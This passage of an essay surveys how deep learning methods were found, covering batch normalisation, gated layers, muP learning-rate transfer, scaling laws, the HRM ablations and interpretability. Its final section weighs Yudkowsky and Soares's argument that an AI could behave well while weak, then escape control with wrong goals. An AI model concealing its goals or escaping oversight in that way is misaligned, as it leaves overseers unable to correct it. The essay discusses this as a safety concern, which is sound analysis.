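In symbols, with a tiny constant *ε* to prevent division by zero:

*x̂* = (*x* − mean) / √(variance + *ε*), and *y* = *γx̂* + *β*

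Suppose four photographs produce the values 10, 10, 14 and 14. Their mean is 12 and their variance is 4, so step 3 turns them into −1, −1, 1 and 1. If a change in the earlier layers doubled all four values, step 3 would still give the same result. Step 4 lets the network undo the normalisation where that helps, and here *γ* = 2 and *β* = 12 would restore the original values. After training, the program uses averages from the training data instead of the mini-batch, so that the network's output for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in the group.

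With batch normalisation, a leading image-recognition network matched its earlier accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. A group of such networks then set a record on ImageNet, leaving the right label out of their top five guesses for only 4.8% of test pictures. Ioffe and Szegedy noted that this was more accurate than human raters.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked by reducing what they called *internal covariate shift*. Each layer's inputs come from earlier layers, so they shift as those layers' weights change during training. If the ninth layer's outputs average 2 at one step and 5 at the next, the tenth layer has to adjust to the new range as well as learn its task. Normalisation should keep the range steady, so that later layers have less adjusting to do.

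Other researchers built on this explanation. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) accepted that the shift was the problem and proposed removing it without mini-batch averages, which are unreliable early in training and useless when a batch contains a single example. But hardly anyone had checked whether the shift slowed training. In their 2017 prize talk, Rahimi and Recht complained about how poorly researchers understood batch normalization.

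### Putting the shift back

If batch normalisation works by removing the shift, restoring the shift should remove the benefit. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, using a standard network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalisation. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so the third network's layers received less stable inputs than the first network's layers did.

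The noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one, and both did much better than the plain network. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to the plain network, it failed to train at all. So shift can do harm, and batch normalisation evidently protects against it, as a defender of the 2015 explanation could point out. But in ordinary training, the inputs to each layer were nearly as stable without batch normalisation as with it, so there was little shift to protect against.

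They also measured shift in a way more closely related to training. For each layer, they calculated the gradient before and after updating the earlier layers. A large difference means that those updates have made the layer's correction out of date. Networks with batch normalisation often had larger differences. In a simplified 25-layer network, the two gradients were almost identical without normalisation and almost unrelated with it, yet the normalised version trained much better.

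Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, so a large step is safe only if the slope changes slowly along the way. For example, the single-weight network that learned to triple its input had a squared error of (2*w* − 6)². With a step size of 0.3, its weight would go from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92, moving farther from the correct weight, 3, each time. If the error were (*w* − 3)², which curves a quarter as sharply, the same step size would take the weight from 1 to 2.2 and then to 2.68.

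Santurkar and colleagues' measurements fitted this account. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less along each step with batch normalisation than without it. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, adding a batch normalisation layer has a smoothing effect. They then tried other ways of rescaling a layer's values. These made the distribution of inputs less stable than in a plain network but worked about as well as batch normalisation, as one would expect if smoothness is what matters. They suggested that the method's benefits might be "somewhat serendipitous".

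Engineers who used batch normalisation in 2015 got the same benefit as those who used it after 2018, so the mistaken explanation hardly affected them. A wrong explanation can still waste researchers' time, because they use it to decide which improvements to try. Some may have spent years trying to reduce internal covariate shift, which did little harm.

The invention wasn't blind luck, however. Ioffe and Szegedy knew from work in the 1990s that a network trains faster if engineers normalise its input data, and they extended this to the layers inside. They also understood one part of the problem exactly. A unit often adds a learned constant, *b*, to its value *u*, and subtracting the mean cancels it:

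(*u* + *b*) − mean(*u* + *b*) = *u* − mean(*u*)

If the gradient calculation leaves out this cancellation, *b* may keep growing forever without changing the loss. Ioffe and Szegedy's models blew up in early experiments when they calculated the normalisation outside gradient descent, so they designed a version that includes it in the gradient calculation. Although they were right about this algebra, they were apparently wrong about the main reason the method helps.

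### Gates with and without a theory

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, did not offer any explanation. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, was testing changes to a part of the transformer called the feed-forward layer. The ordinary version multiplies its inputs *x* by a set of weights *W*, applies a fixed function *f* (such as turning negative sums into zero), and multiplies the result by more weights, *W*₂. A *gated* version calculates a further sum for each unit, using weights *V*, and multiplies the two together:

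ordinary: *f*(*xW*) *W*₂

gated: (*f*(*xW*) × *xV*) *W*₂

The first sum therefore controls how much of the second gets through. If the first sum is 3 and the second is −0.5, the unit outputs their product, −1.5. If the first sum is −2, the function turns it into zero, so the unit outputs zero whatever the second sum is.

Gated layers have three sets of weights rather than two, so Shazeer reduced the number of units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the amount of computation the same. He compared three ordinary layers, which differed in the function *f*, with five gated ones. After full training, the ordinary networks had losses between 1.677 and 1.683 on new text, and the gated ones between 1.633 and 1.663. Even a gated layer with no function *f* had a lower loss than every ordinary layer. The differences were small, but in shorter runs that Shazeer repeated four times, the results for each design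 typically varied by 0.01 or less.

Shazeer ended the paper by saying that he could not explain the results: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

His choice of what to test was not random, though. Gates go back to the *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, and in that case the explanation came before the method. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward some numbers as a memory. To work out how an early item affected the final error, gradient descent multiplies one factor for every step in between. In 1991 Hochreiter showed that this product tends to vanish or explode. After 100 steps, it is about 0.00003 if every factor is 0.9, and about 14,000 if every factor is 1.1. In the first case, the network gets practically no correction for a mistake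 about something it read 100 steps earlier.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore designed a memory cell that keeps the factor at 1, because the network adds new information to the cell instead of rewriting the old. Gates control what enters and leaves the cell. Their explanation was correct, and it led them almost directly to the remedy. But it concerned one failure of one kind of network, and they didn't need a theory of intelligence to find it. It also doesn't explain Shazeer's results, because his layers process each token separately and keep no memory between tokens.

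Gated layers are now common in open-source language models, according to Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, who offer an explanation six years after Shazeer's paper. In a network with many weights, the loss can be steep in some directions and shallow in others. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, so progress in the shallowest is slow. The *condition number*, *κ*, is roughly the ratio between the two, and in the setting that Lyu and colleagues study, the loss after *t* steps is at most this fraction of its starting value:

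(1 − 1/*κ*)^*t*

With a condition number of 100, getting this fraction down to 1% takes 459 steps. With a condition number of 10, it takes 44.

Lyu and colleagues prove that a gate reduces the condition number of a very wide two-layer network with random inputs. The condition number grows in proportion to *n*/*d* without the gate and *n*/*d*² with it, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* the number of input values in each. For a million examples of 100 values each, ignoring constants, the gate reduces it from 10,000 to 100. In experiments with larger networks, including the language model GPT-2, gates had little effect on the gap between a network's loss on training examples and on new ones. Lyu and colleagues conclude that gates mainly help gradient descent fit the training data faster, which is similar to what Santurkar and colleagues found for batch normalisation.

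A proof about two layers may not apply to a language model with dozens of layers. If it does, it will explain Shazeer's layers without changing how engineers use them. Engineers adopted these layers without an explanation, although nobody knows whether an earlier one would have led to a better gate.

### From a cat's visual cortex to the convolutional network

Convolution is the best-known method inspired by the brain. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded signals from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They had been projecting dots from glass slides with little success when one cell fired rapidly in response to the faint shadow of a slide's edge as they pushed the slide into the projector. They later described *simple cells*, which respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and *complex cells*, which respond to such an edge anywhere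 in a small region. They suggested that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells.

In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the neocognitron. Some of its layers detected patterns in small patches of a picture. These alternated with layers whose units responded if any of several neighbouring detectors did, so the network could recognise a handwritten character even if it was shifted or slightly distorted. Fukushima trained it with a rule that strengthened the connections of the most active units, rather than with gradient descent.

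Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories kept the layers of local detectors and trained the whole network with gradient descent. In 1989 they applied it to handwritten digits from US postal codes. Their network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 independent weights, because detectors in different places shared weights. It learned from 7,291 digits and misread 5% of 2,007 new ones.

Hubel and Wiesel's work gave the engineers the ideas that a unit should respond to only a small patch of the image, that later layers should combine simple patterns into more complicated ones, and that a pattern's exact position should matter less in later layers. Other essential parts did not come from the brain. Shared weights require units to have the same connection strengths, but a cell in one part of the cortex has no known way to copy those of a cell in another part. Neuroscientists also disagree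 about whether the brain does anything like sending exact corrections back through all its layers. Kittens learn to see without labelled pictures, while the networks were trained on thousands of them.

Hubel and Wiesel had described only a few early steps of vision in cats, but this was enough to give Fukushima a design. The design works because, as Brooks pointed out, an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, which has little to do with how cats see. Engineers had been sliding filters along electrical signals for decades, and someone might have reached convolution from that work, though it is impossible to say how much later.

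Convolution has not proved indispensable either. In 2020 researchers at Google trained *vision transformers*, which cut a picture into patches and have to learn most of the relations between them. The transformers did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. Convolution, an idea from the brain, seems to have worked as a substitute for data, which made it very valuable when data were scarce. This roughly fits Sutton's bitter lesson.

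### What neuroscience and AI exchange now

Recent AI seems to depend less on neuroscience than convolution did. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the machinery behind AI's latest achievements owes neuroscience "surprisingly little". His citation analysis suggests that neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. The historian of science Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

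Citations may be a poor measure of influence, though. One of two replies to Duarte listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. The other notes that many design choices in current AI resemble supposed properties of the brain. Such a resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, since engineers may have independently developed a solution that also evolved in the brain.

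Such a history would include David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs for almost two decades and also has a post at Stanford University. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with him about how neuroscience and AI grew apart. According to its caption, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term.

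*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that Sussillo wrote with LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others, is more confident. It describes neuroscience as an important driver of progress in AI and calls for investment in basic research that combines the two fields. Its claim about the past is easy to defend, because neural networks began as a simplified model of brain cells. It is less clear that new findings in neuroscience will be as useful to engineers as Hubel and Wiesel's findings from the 1950s.

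### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a recent design inspired by the brain, shows how hard it is to tell which part of a design accounts for its performance. Guan Wang and colleagues published it in June 2025. It has two connected modules, based on the way the brain seems to process information at different speeds. A fast, low-level module works through the details of a problem, and a slower, high-level module updates a more abstract plan. The two alternate until the model produces a signal to stop.

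Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM had only 27 million weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It trained on only 1,000 tasks, yet its makers reported a score of 41%. The result attracted millions of views online, and many people took it as evidence that a brain-like design could replace enormous scale.

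ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, then tested HRM on hidden puzzles. According to the summary in *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, HRM scored 32% on them, which was impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also ran ablations, and *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the performance came "from an unexpected source".

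Replacing the two-level hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that feeds the model's result back in so it can refine its answer over several rounds. Wang and colleagues had included the loop in their design, but the public excitement was about the hierarchy.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then built the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces HRM's two modules with a single network and keeps the repeated refinement. It has about 7 million weights, roughly a quarter as many as HRM. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 for the model, and awarded the paper describing it first place among the papers in its 2025 competition. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also treats the separate modules as irrelevant to its analysis of HRM, and reports several other changes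 that together raised HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that 10.75 percentage points of the smaller model's score came from generating 1,000 answers to altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote. The model also receives a label identifying each puzzle, and its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced this label with a blank or random one. A person can solve these puzzles without such a label, so the model was relying on something narrower than a general ability to work out rules.

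Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation of batch normalisation about three years after it was proposed, while ARC Prize tested the popular explanation of HRM after only about two months. The faster correction was useful because anyone who credited the hierarchy for HRM's performance might have added a third level instead of removing the second. Ablations identify where the benefit comes from, which is often what an engineer needs to know next, but they don't on their own explain why repeated refinement helps.

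### Dividing up algorithmic progress

A few selected examples can make either theory or tinkering look important. It is more systematic to estimate how much each new method has reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance. By one estimate, better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this improvement came from.

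Researchers removed important innovations of the period from small models and measured how much more computation the models needed without them. Together, these innovations reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 10. Other papers' estimates for further innovations added another factor of less than 10. The total was therefore below 100, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

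Much of the difference arose because the value of some methods depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows as training uses more computation. Suppose, for example, that with *C* units of computation, the part of the loss that training can still reduce is *C*^(−0.04) for an old method and *C*^(−0.05) for a new one. The old method then needs *C*^1.25 units to match the new one, so the new one is *C*^0.25 times more efficient. This is a factor of 100 at 10⁸ units and 1,000 at 10¹². An ablation on small models would greatly understate the benefit for large ones.

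After allowing for this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930, within a factor of about three of the original estimate. Most of this gain came from the change from LSTMs to transformers. They found that many of the other innovations they tested depended much less on scale.

An invention can have a large effect without being an insight into intelligence. Pessimists have always said that progress needs new insights, and they may feel vindicated if one change, the transformer, matters more than dozens of small adjustments. But the eight researchers who introduced it in 2017, Shazeer among them, had a largely practical motive. An LSTM must process words in order, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits modern chips. They also argued that it would learn connections between distant words more easily, because information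 travels between any two words in a single step. This addresses the difficulty Hochreiter had analysed in 1991. They tested many variants, and they had no theory predicting that the transformer's advantage would grow with scale.

Studies like Gundlach and colleagues' measure what a method contributes to a trained network, however its inventors found it, so they can't show whether it came from insight or from trial and error. Batch normalisation's measured contribution would be the same whether it was explained by internal covariate shift, by a smoother loss landscape, or not at all.

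To separate the contribution of understanding from that of trial and error, historians would need to know what researchers expected before each experiment and how many failed attempts preceded each success. Companies rarely publish this. A few cases are fairly clear from the papers, such as the rule for transferring learning rates from small networks to large ones, which Greg Yang and colleagues derived mathematically. Most inventions combine the two, with researchers using partial knowledge to choose what to try. Suppose one laboratory finds a better layer after testing 1,000 variants at random, and another finds the same layer after testing ten that its researchers had good reason to choose. Understanding let the second laboratory run 99% fewer experiments, but an ablation of the finished layer would give the same result for both.

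## Whether a theory of deep learning is possible and what it would be for

Greg Yang and colleagues' rule for learning rates is one of the few cases in which engineers could use mathematics to work out how to set up a large network before training it. It could be a lucky exception or an early piece of a general theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a general theory is emerging, but they admit that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

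Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, by analogy with mechanics in physics. During training, gradients move a network through the space of possible weights, much as forces move objects through physical space. They want to predict quantities such as the loss without following any single weight, as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule. The theory should start from the training rule, make numerical predictions that experiments could contradict, and specify where it stops applying. They aim for accuracy on average rather than guarantees about the worst case.

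Deep learning theorists have an advantage over physicists because nothing about training is hidden from them. Their work is still difficult because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a good mathematical description of the data.

### Five lines of evidence

Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A *deep linear network* leaves out the fixed functions between layers, so it only multiplies and adds. The smallest example has two weights, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by their product, *p*. If the weights start out equal and the steps are tiny, *p* approaches the correct value, *s*, like this:

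d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(*s* − *p*)

Suppose *p* starts at 0.01. It gets halfway to *s* at time 0.75 if *s* is 4, but not until time 2.3 if *s* is 1. A larger linear network with a strong pattern and a weak pattern in its data therefore learns the strong one first. Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked this out in 2014. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

Another approach is to imagine an infinitely large network, much as physicists imagine a gas with infinitely many particles. Very wide networks train in one of two ways. In the *lazy* regime, each weight hardly moves, but many tiny changes add up to a different output. In the *rich* regime, the hidden units learn to detect new features. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate one with three units. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1,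 its weights clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, though the loss still fell.

There are also simple empirical laws. The single-weight network with an error of (2*w* − 6)² has a curvature of 8, and gradient descent on it diverges if the step size is above 2/8, or 0.25, which is why a step size of 0.3 sent its weight farther and farther from 3. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when a large network trains on all its examples at once, its greatest curvature typically rises to about 2/*η*, the threshold for instability at step size *η*, and stays there. Theorists can now explain fairly well why the curvature stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

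The fourth kind of evidence concerns *hyperparameters*, the settings that people choose, such as the learning rate. For example, if engineers double the learning rate, double the number of examples in each mini-batch and take half as many steps, ordinary gradient descent often follows nearly the same path. Theorists have explained this rule by treating training as smooth motion with random noise.

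Finally, different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures, trained on the same pictures, can produce almost identical images when they start from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign of a simple common cause. They caution that how similar networks appear internally depends on how researchers measure similarity.

The five lines of evidence differ in strength. The solvable networks and infinite limits show that a theory of simplified networks is possible. The empirical laws and similarities are facts that a theory would have to explain, and a neat pattern doesn't guarantee an explanation. Simon and colleagues mention Kepler's laws, which Newton later explained. But eighteenth-century astronomers also had a simple formula for the planets' distances from the sun, the Titius–Bode law. The law fitted Uranus when William Herschel discovered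 the planet, but later failed badly for Neptune. The work on hyperparameters is the best evidence because engineers already use it.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Yang and colleagues' method is called the *maximal update parametrisation*, or muP. A very simple network shows the problem it solves. The network has one input, *x*, and *n* hidden units. Each unit multiplies *x* by an input weight, *u*, and the network multiplies the result by an output weight, *v*, and adds everything up:

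output = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) × *x*

Engineers normally start the input weights at a size of around 1 and the output weights at around 1/√*n*, with random signs. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the output starts at a moderate size however wide the network is. But a training step pushes all the units in a direction that corrects the same error, so its effects add up instead of cancelling. If *θ* is the step size multiplied by the error, the sum in brackets changes by roughly:

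*θ* × (*u*₁² + … + *u*ₙ²) + *θ* × (*v*₁² + … + *v*ₙ²) ≈ *θn* + *θ*

The *θn* term comes from correcting the output weights, and the *θ* term comes from correcting the input weights. When *θ* is 0.01, the total change is about 1 for a network of 100 units and about 100 for a network of 10,000.

An engineer could prevent this by making the learning rate 100 times smaller for the wider network. But then the input weights' contribution would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, and they would practically stop learning. Therefore, no single learning rate suits both layers of a very wide network.

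With muP, each layer has its own rule. In this network, muP starts the output weights at around 1/*n*, divides their step size by *n*, and multiplies the step size for the input weights by *n*. Both contributions are then about *θ* at any width, so an engineer can find a good *θ* on a narrow network and copy it to a wide one. Large language models are usually trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and Yang and colleagues derived slightly different rules for it.

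*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested the method. On small photographs, the best learning rate for an ordinary network shifted by about a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 to 8,192. With muP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

The most ambitious test, with help from Microsoft's collaborators at OpenAI, used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The researchers reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million weights, and trained this small model 467 times with randomly chosen settings. They used 4 billion tokens in 350 of the runs and 16 billion in the other 117. They then copied the best settings to the full-sized model and trained it on 300 billion tokens. Since computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, the search cost this fraction of the final run:

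40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) = 0.065

*Tensor Programs V* rounds this to 7%. Trying even one alternative setting on the full-sized model would have cost another 100%.

The resulting model had a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. But the new run mistakenly used a different method of representing word positions, and it stored numbers less precisely, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with muP. Tests on translation and on BERT, an older language model from Google, are more convincing. When the researchers copied settings from a small model to a large one, training diverged without muP but went well with it.

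### Why the rule works at all

The mathematics behind muP describes networks as their width approaches infinity, but engineers train networks of finite width. *Tensor Programs V* describes it as a puzzle that the best learning rate stops changing at fairly small widths while the loss keeps improving as the network gets wider. If the loss stopped changing just as early, there would be no point in training the wide network.

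*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP* (2025) shows that with µP the best learning rate settles at a constant above zero as width grows. The proof covers only deep linear networks trained on all their data at once. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that the method is useful only if the best rate settles quickly as width grows.

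Other papers question part of the original explanation. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that muP's assumptions about how updates line up with a layer's inputs fail in practice. It attributes much of the success on longer runs to *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise notes that the benefit appears mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that learning rates transfer well even when assumptions fail, and examines why.

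The theory is also incomplete in practice. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that muP handles changes in width, but longer runs still need lower learning rates. The paper adds a rule that scales the learning rate inversely with the cube root of the number of steps, so a run eight times as long would use half the rate.

Like batch normalisation, muP worked for reasons its inventors had not fully understood. But Yang and colleagues worked out mathematically how much to change each layer's learning rate, whereas Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation only suggested that normalising would help. Engineers would have had trouble finding the right combination of learning rates by varying one setting at a time, because a wrong rule for one layer changes the best setting for the others.

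### Attempts to explain scaling laws

Nobody has explained scaling laws as successfully. The exponent in a scaling law determines how many more weights or tokens a model needs to improve by a given amount. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.353, halving one of the penalties would take 1,024 times as many weights or tokens instead of about seven.

One proposed explanation is geometric. Suppose a network predicts the answer for a new example from the most similar one in its training data. If examples can vary in only one way, like points on a line, halving the typical gap between them takes twice as many examples. If they can vary in ten independent ways, it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. The error then falls as a power of the amount of data, with a smaller exponent when the data vary in more independent ways.

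Another explanation is that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, and networks learn the common ones first. Suppose the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.5. After a network has learned the *n* most common skills, the loss from the others is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, so the network must learn four times as many skills to halve it. This would explain how a network can learn arithmetic quite suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly.

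Because both accounts produce a power law, the shape of the curve can't show which is right. A better test would be to predict the exponent from measurements of the data before training the networks. Simon and colleagues say no theory can do this reliably in realistic settings, though recent work has made some progress. For now, engineers have to measure the exponent, which may depend on the architecture and the training method as well as the data.

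### Objections to the project

Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one, which may mean that none exists. Simon and colleagues reply that modern networks have given theorists new things to explain, that many people from other fields have joined the search, and that major sciences took decades to develop. The number of people searching is weak evidence that a theory is possible, since alchemy also attracted talented people, including Newton. A better reason for hope is that theorists can test their ideas quickly and cheaply, as Santurkar and colleagues did with batch normalisation.

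Sceptics also complain that theorists understand only toy networks. Simon and colleagues accept that working up to large language models will take a long time, but think that theories of individual parts can be useful sooner. The obvious example is muP. This is a good answer to anyone who says theory is useless, but it is less persuasive as evidence for a unified theory. Theorists might keep producing separate rules for learning rates, batch sizes and depth that never combine into one explanation.

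A related worry is that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to explain how a model behaves, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They think people will need all three. That seems right, but it also means that a complete learning mechanics might not let anyone predict how a model will respond to a dangerous request.

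They reply only briefly to the suggestion that we need a theory of data instead, saying that we need both. The objection deserves more attention. If different image generators trained on the same pictures produce the same images, much of the explanation may lie in the pictures. Learning mechanics could then be correct and still leave out most of what people want to know.

The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. That forecast looks less likely to hold now that OpenAI's system has produced its proof about fluids. But they also argued that people need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI, and mathematicians have struggled to learn anything from that proof, which supports this argument.

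### Two principles from Poggio and Gabrieli

In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) want principles that apply to brains as well as machines. They expect evolved and engineered intelligence to have closely related explanations. They compare AI today to electricity after Alessandro Volta built a battery in 1800 but before James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s.

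Their first principle, *sparse compositionality*, is that useful calculations consist of many small steps, each with only a few inputs. Suppose a function has eight inputs and each can take ten values. A table of its output for every combination of inputs would need 100 million entries. But if the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one is left, it has seven steps. If the intermediate results also take ten values, each step needs a table of 100 entries, for a total of 700. A deep network is well suited to such functions because each layer builds its results from those of the layer before.

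Poggio and Gabrieli say this principle follows from the mathematics of computation. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently has such a structure, because computers work in small steps. This is well established, but it shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. Encrypting a message is also an efficient calculation made of small steps, yet cryptographers design ciphers so that nobody can learn the key from examples.

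The second principle, *genericity*, is supposed to fill this gap. It holds that the functions people care about contain simple signals, such as an overall upward trend, that gradient descent can follow. Some functions lack such signals. For example, it is easy to calculate whether the number of heads in 20 coin tosses is odd, but knowing only 19 of the tosses gives no clue to the answer, so a learner that is partly right does no better than one that guesses.

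Poggio and Gabrieli call genericity a conjecture, and most of their explanation depends on it. Without it, their theory would not distinguish a photograph, which networks can learn to recognise, from a cipher, which they can't learn to break. Most natural tasks plausibly offer some partial signal, since animals learn many of them gradually. To turn this into a theory, researchers would have to measure such signals in real data and use them to predict which tasks networks will learn easily and which they won't. They would then have part of the theory of data that learning mechanics needs.

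### Explanations that only fit one case

A theory can also fail by explaining too little. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) complain that researchers invent a separate explanation for each strange result. Two such results, both rare in practical training, are *double descent* and *grokking*. In double descent, a network's error on new examples falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early but gets new ones right only much later, and often suddenly.

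To show how easy such explanations are to invent, they made up a theory that networks improve when more of their weights are prime numbers. After rounding the weights, they found that the number of primes tracked the network's performance in examples of both double descent and grokking. Building networks with more prime weights would still be a waste of time. They want explanations that also correctly predict cases not used to develop them, and that help people train better networks.

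The first demand is hard to dispute. The second could discourage valuable work, because usefulness is difficult to foresee. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that researchers can predict it better than chance. But Yang and Edward Hu originally developed muP to study how infinitely wide networks learn, which sounded extremely impractical. *Tensor Programs V*, the fifth paper in its series, describes itself as the first major practical payoff.

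### Whether it would explain intelligence

Even a complete learning mechanics might explain only training. Gradient descent follows the same rule whether a network is learning to translate French or memorising random labels. A theory that covers both cases would explain how the weights change, but the reason only one produces anything useful lies in the data.

Simon and colleagues suggest that this could be an opportunity. People produce language, so theorists who worked out what structure networks exploit in it might also learn something fundamental about people. That would be closer to an account of the mind than anything in the mathematics of learning rates. Poggio and Gabrieli's principles are meant to cover brains directly, but they are conditions for being able to learn a task at all. A physicist and a network that recognises handwritten digits both satisfy them, so the principles don't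 distinguish general intelligence from a narrow skill.

Pessimists who want to know what intelligence is would therefore have to keep waiting, but those who only want better guidance than trial and error might be satisfied much sooner. Nobody predicted how much the transformer would gain from extra computation. If theorists could predict which architectures will gain most, laboratories could choose between research projects more sensibly without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

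### Taking a trained network apart

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study how trained networks work. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometry, a method nobody had programmed. On an ordinary clock, 9 corresponds to 270° and 5 to 150°. These add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

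The network had grokked, meaning that its performance on new sums jumped after a long delay. But Nanda and colleagues saw the trigonometric method develop gradually before the jump. Jeffares and van der Schaar consider this a good use of a strange result, because it shows that researchers should look for measures of steady progress behind sudden changes.

Interpretability researchers look for *features* and *circuits* in language models. Features are patterns in the network's internal numbers that correspond to something recognisable, and circuits combine features into further ones. Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction in the space of those numbers, that it sits in an identifiable part of the network and that few features are active at once. Simon and colleagues observe that the field remains largely qualitative and relies heavily on human judgement. They hope learning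 mechanics will show when these assumptions hold. For now, a researcher who finds a convincing circuit may have explained one behaviour of a model very well without knowing how much else the model is doing.

### Whether safety requires explanation

Yudkowsky and Soares think that companies may well build superhuman AI with methods nobody understands, but that they won't be able to make it safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

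1. Training rewards good behaviour, and many different internal goals could produce the same behaviour in training.
2. Engineers can test an AI system only before it is powerful enough to escape their control, and it may behave differently afterwards.
3. If it then turns out to have the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
4. So engineers must get its goals right the first time, which they can't do without understanding how it works.

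This is a stronger case for needing an explanation than any of the arguments about *building* AI, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Boiler explosions killed people throughout the nineteenth century, but there were still engineers to build better boilers. The argument depends most on the second premise. If dangerous abilities develop gradually, engineers may see small failures first and learn from them. But if an AI system behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise, its good record is no evidence of what it will do later.

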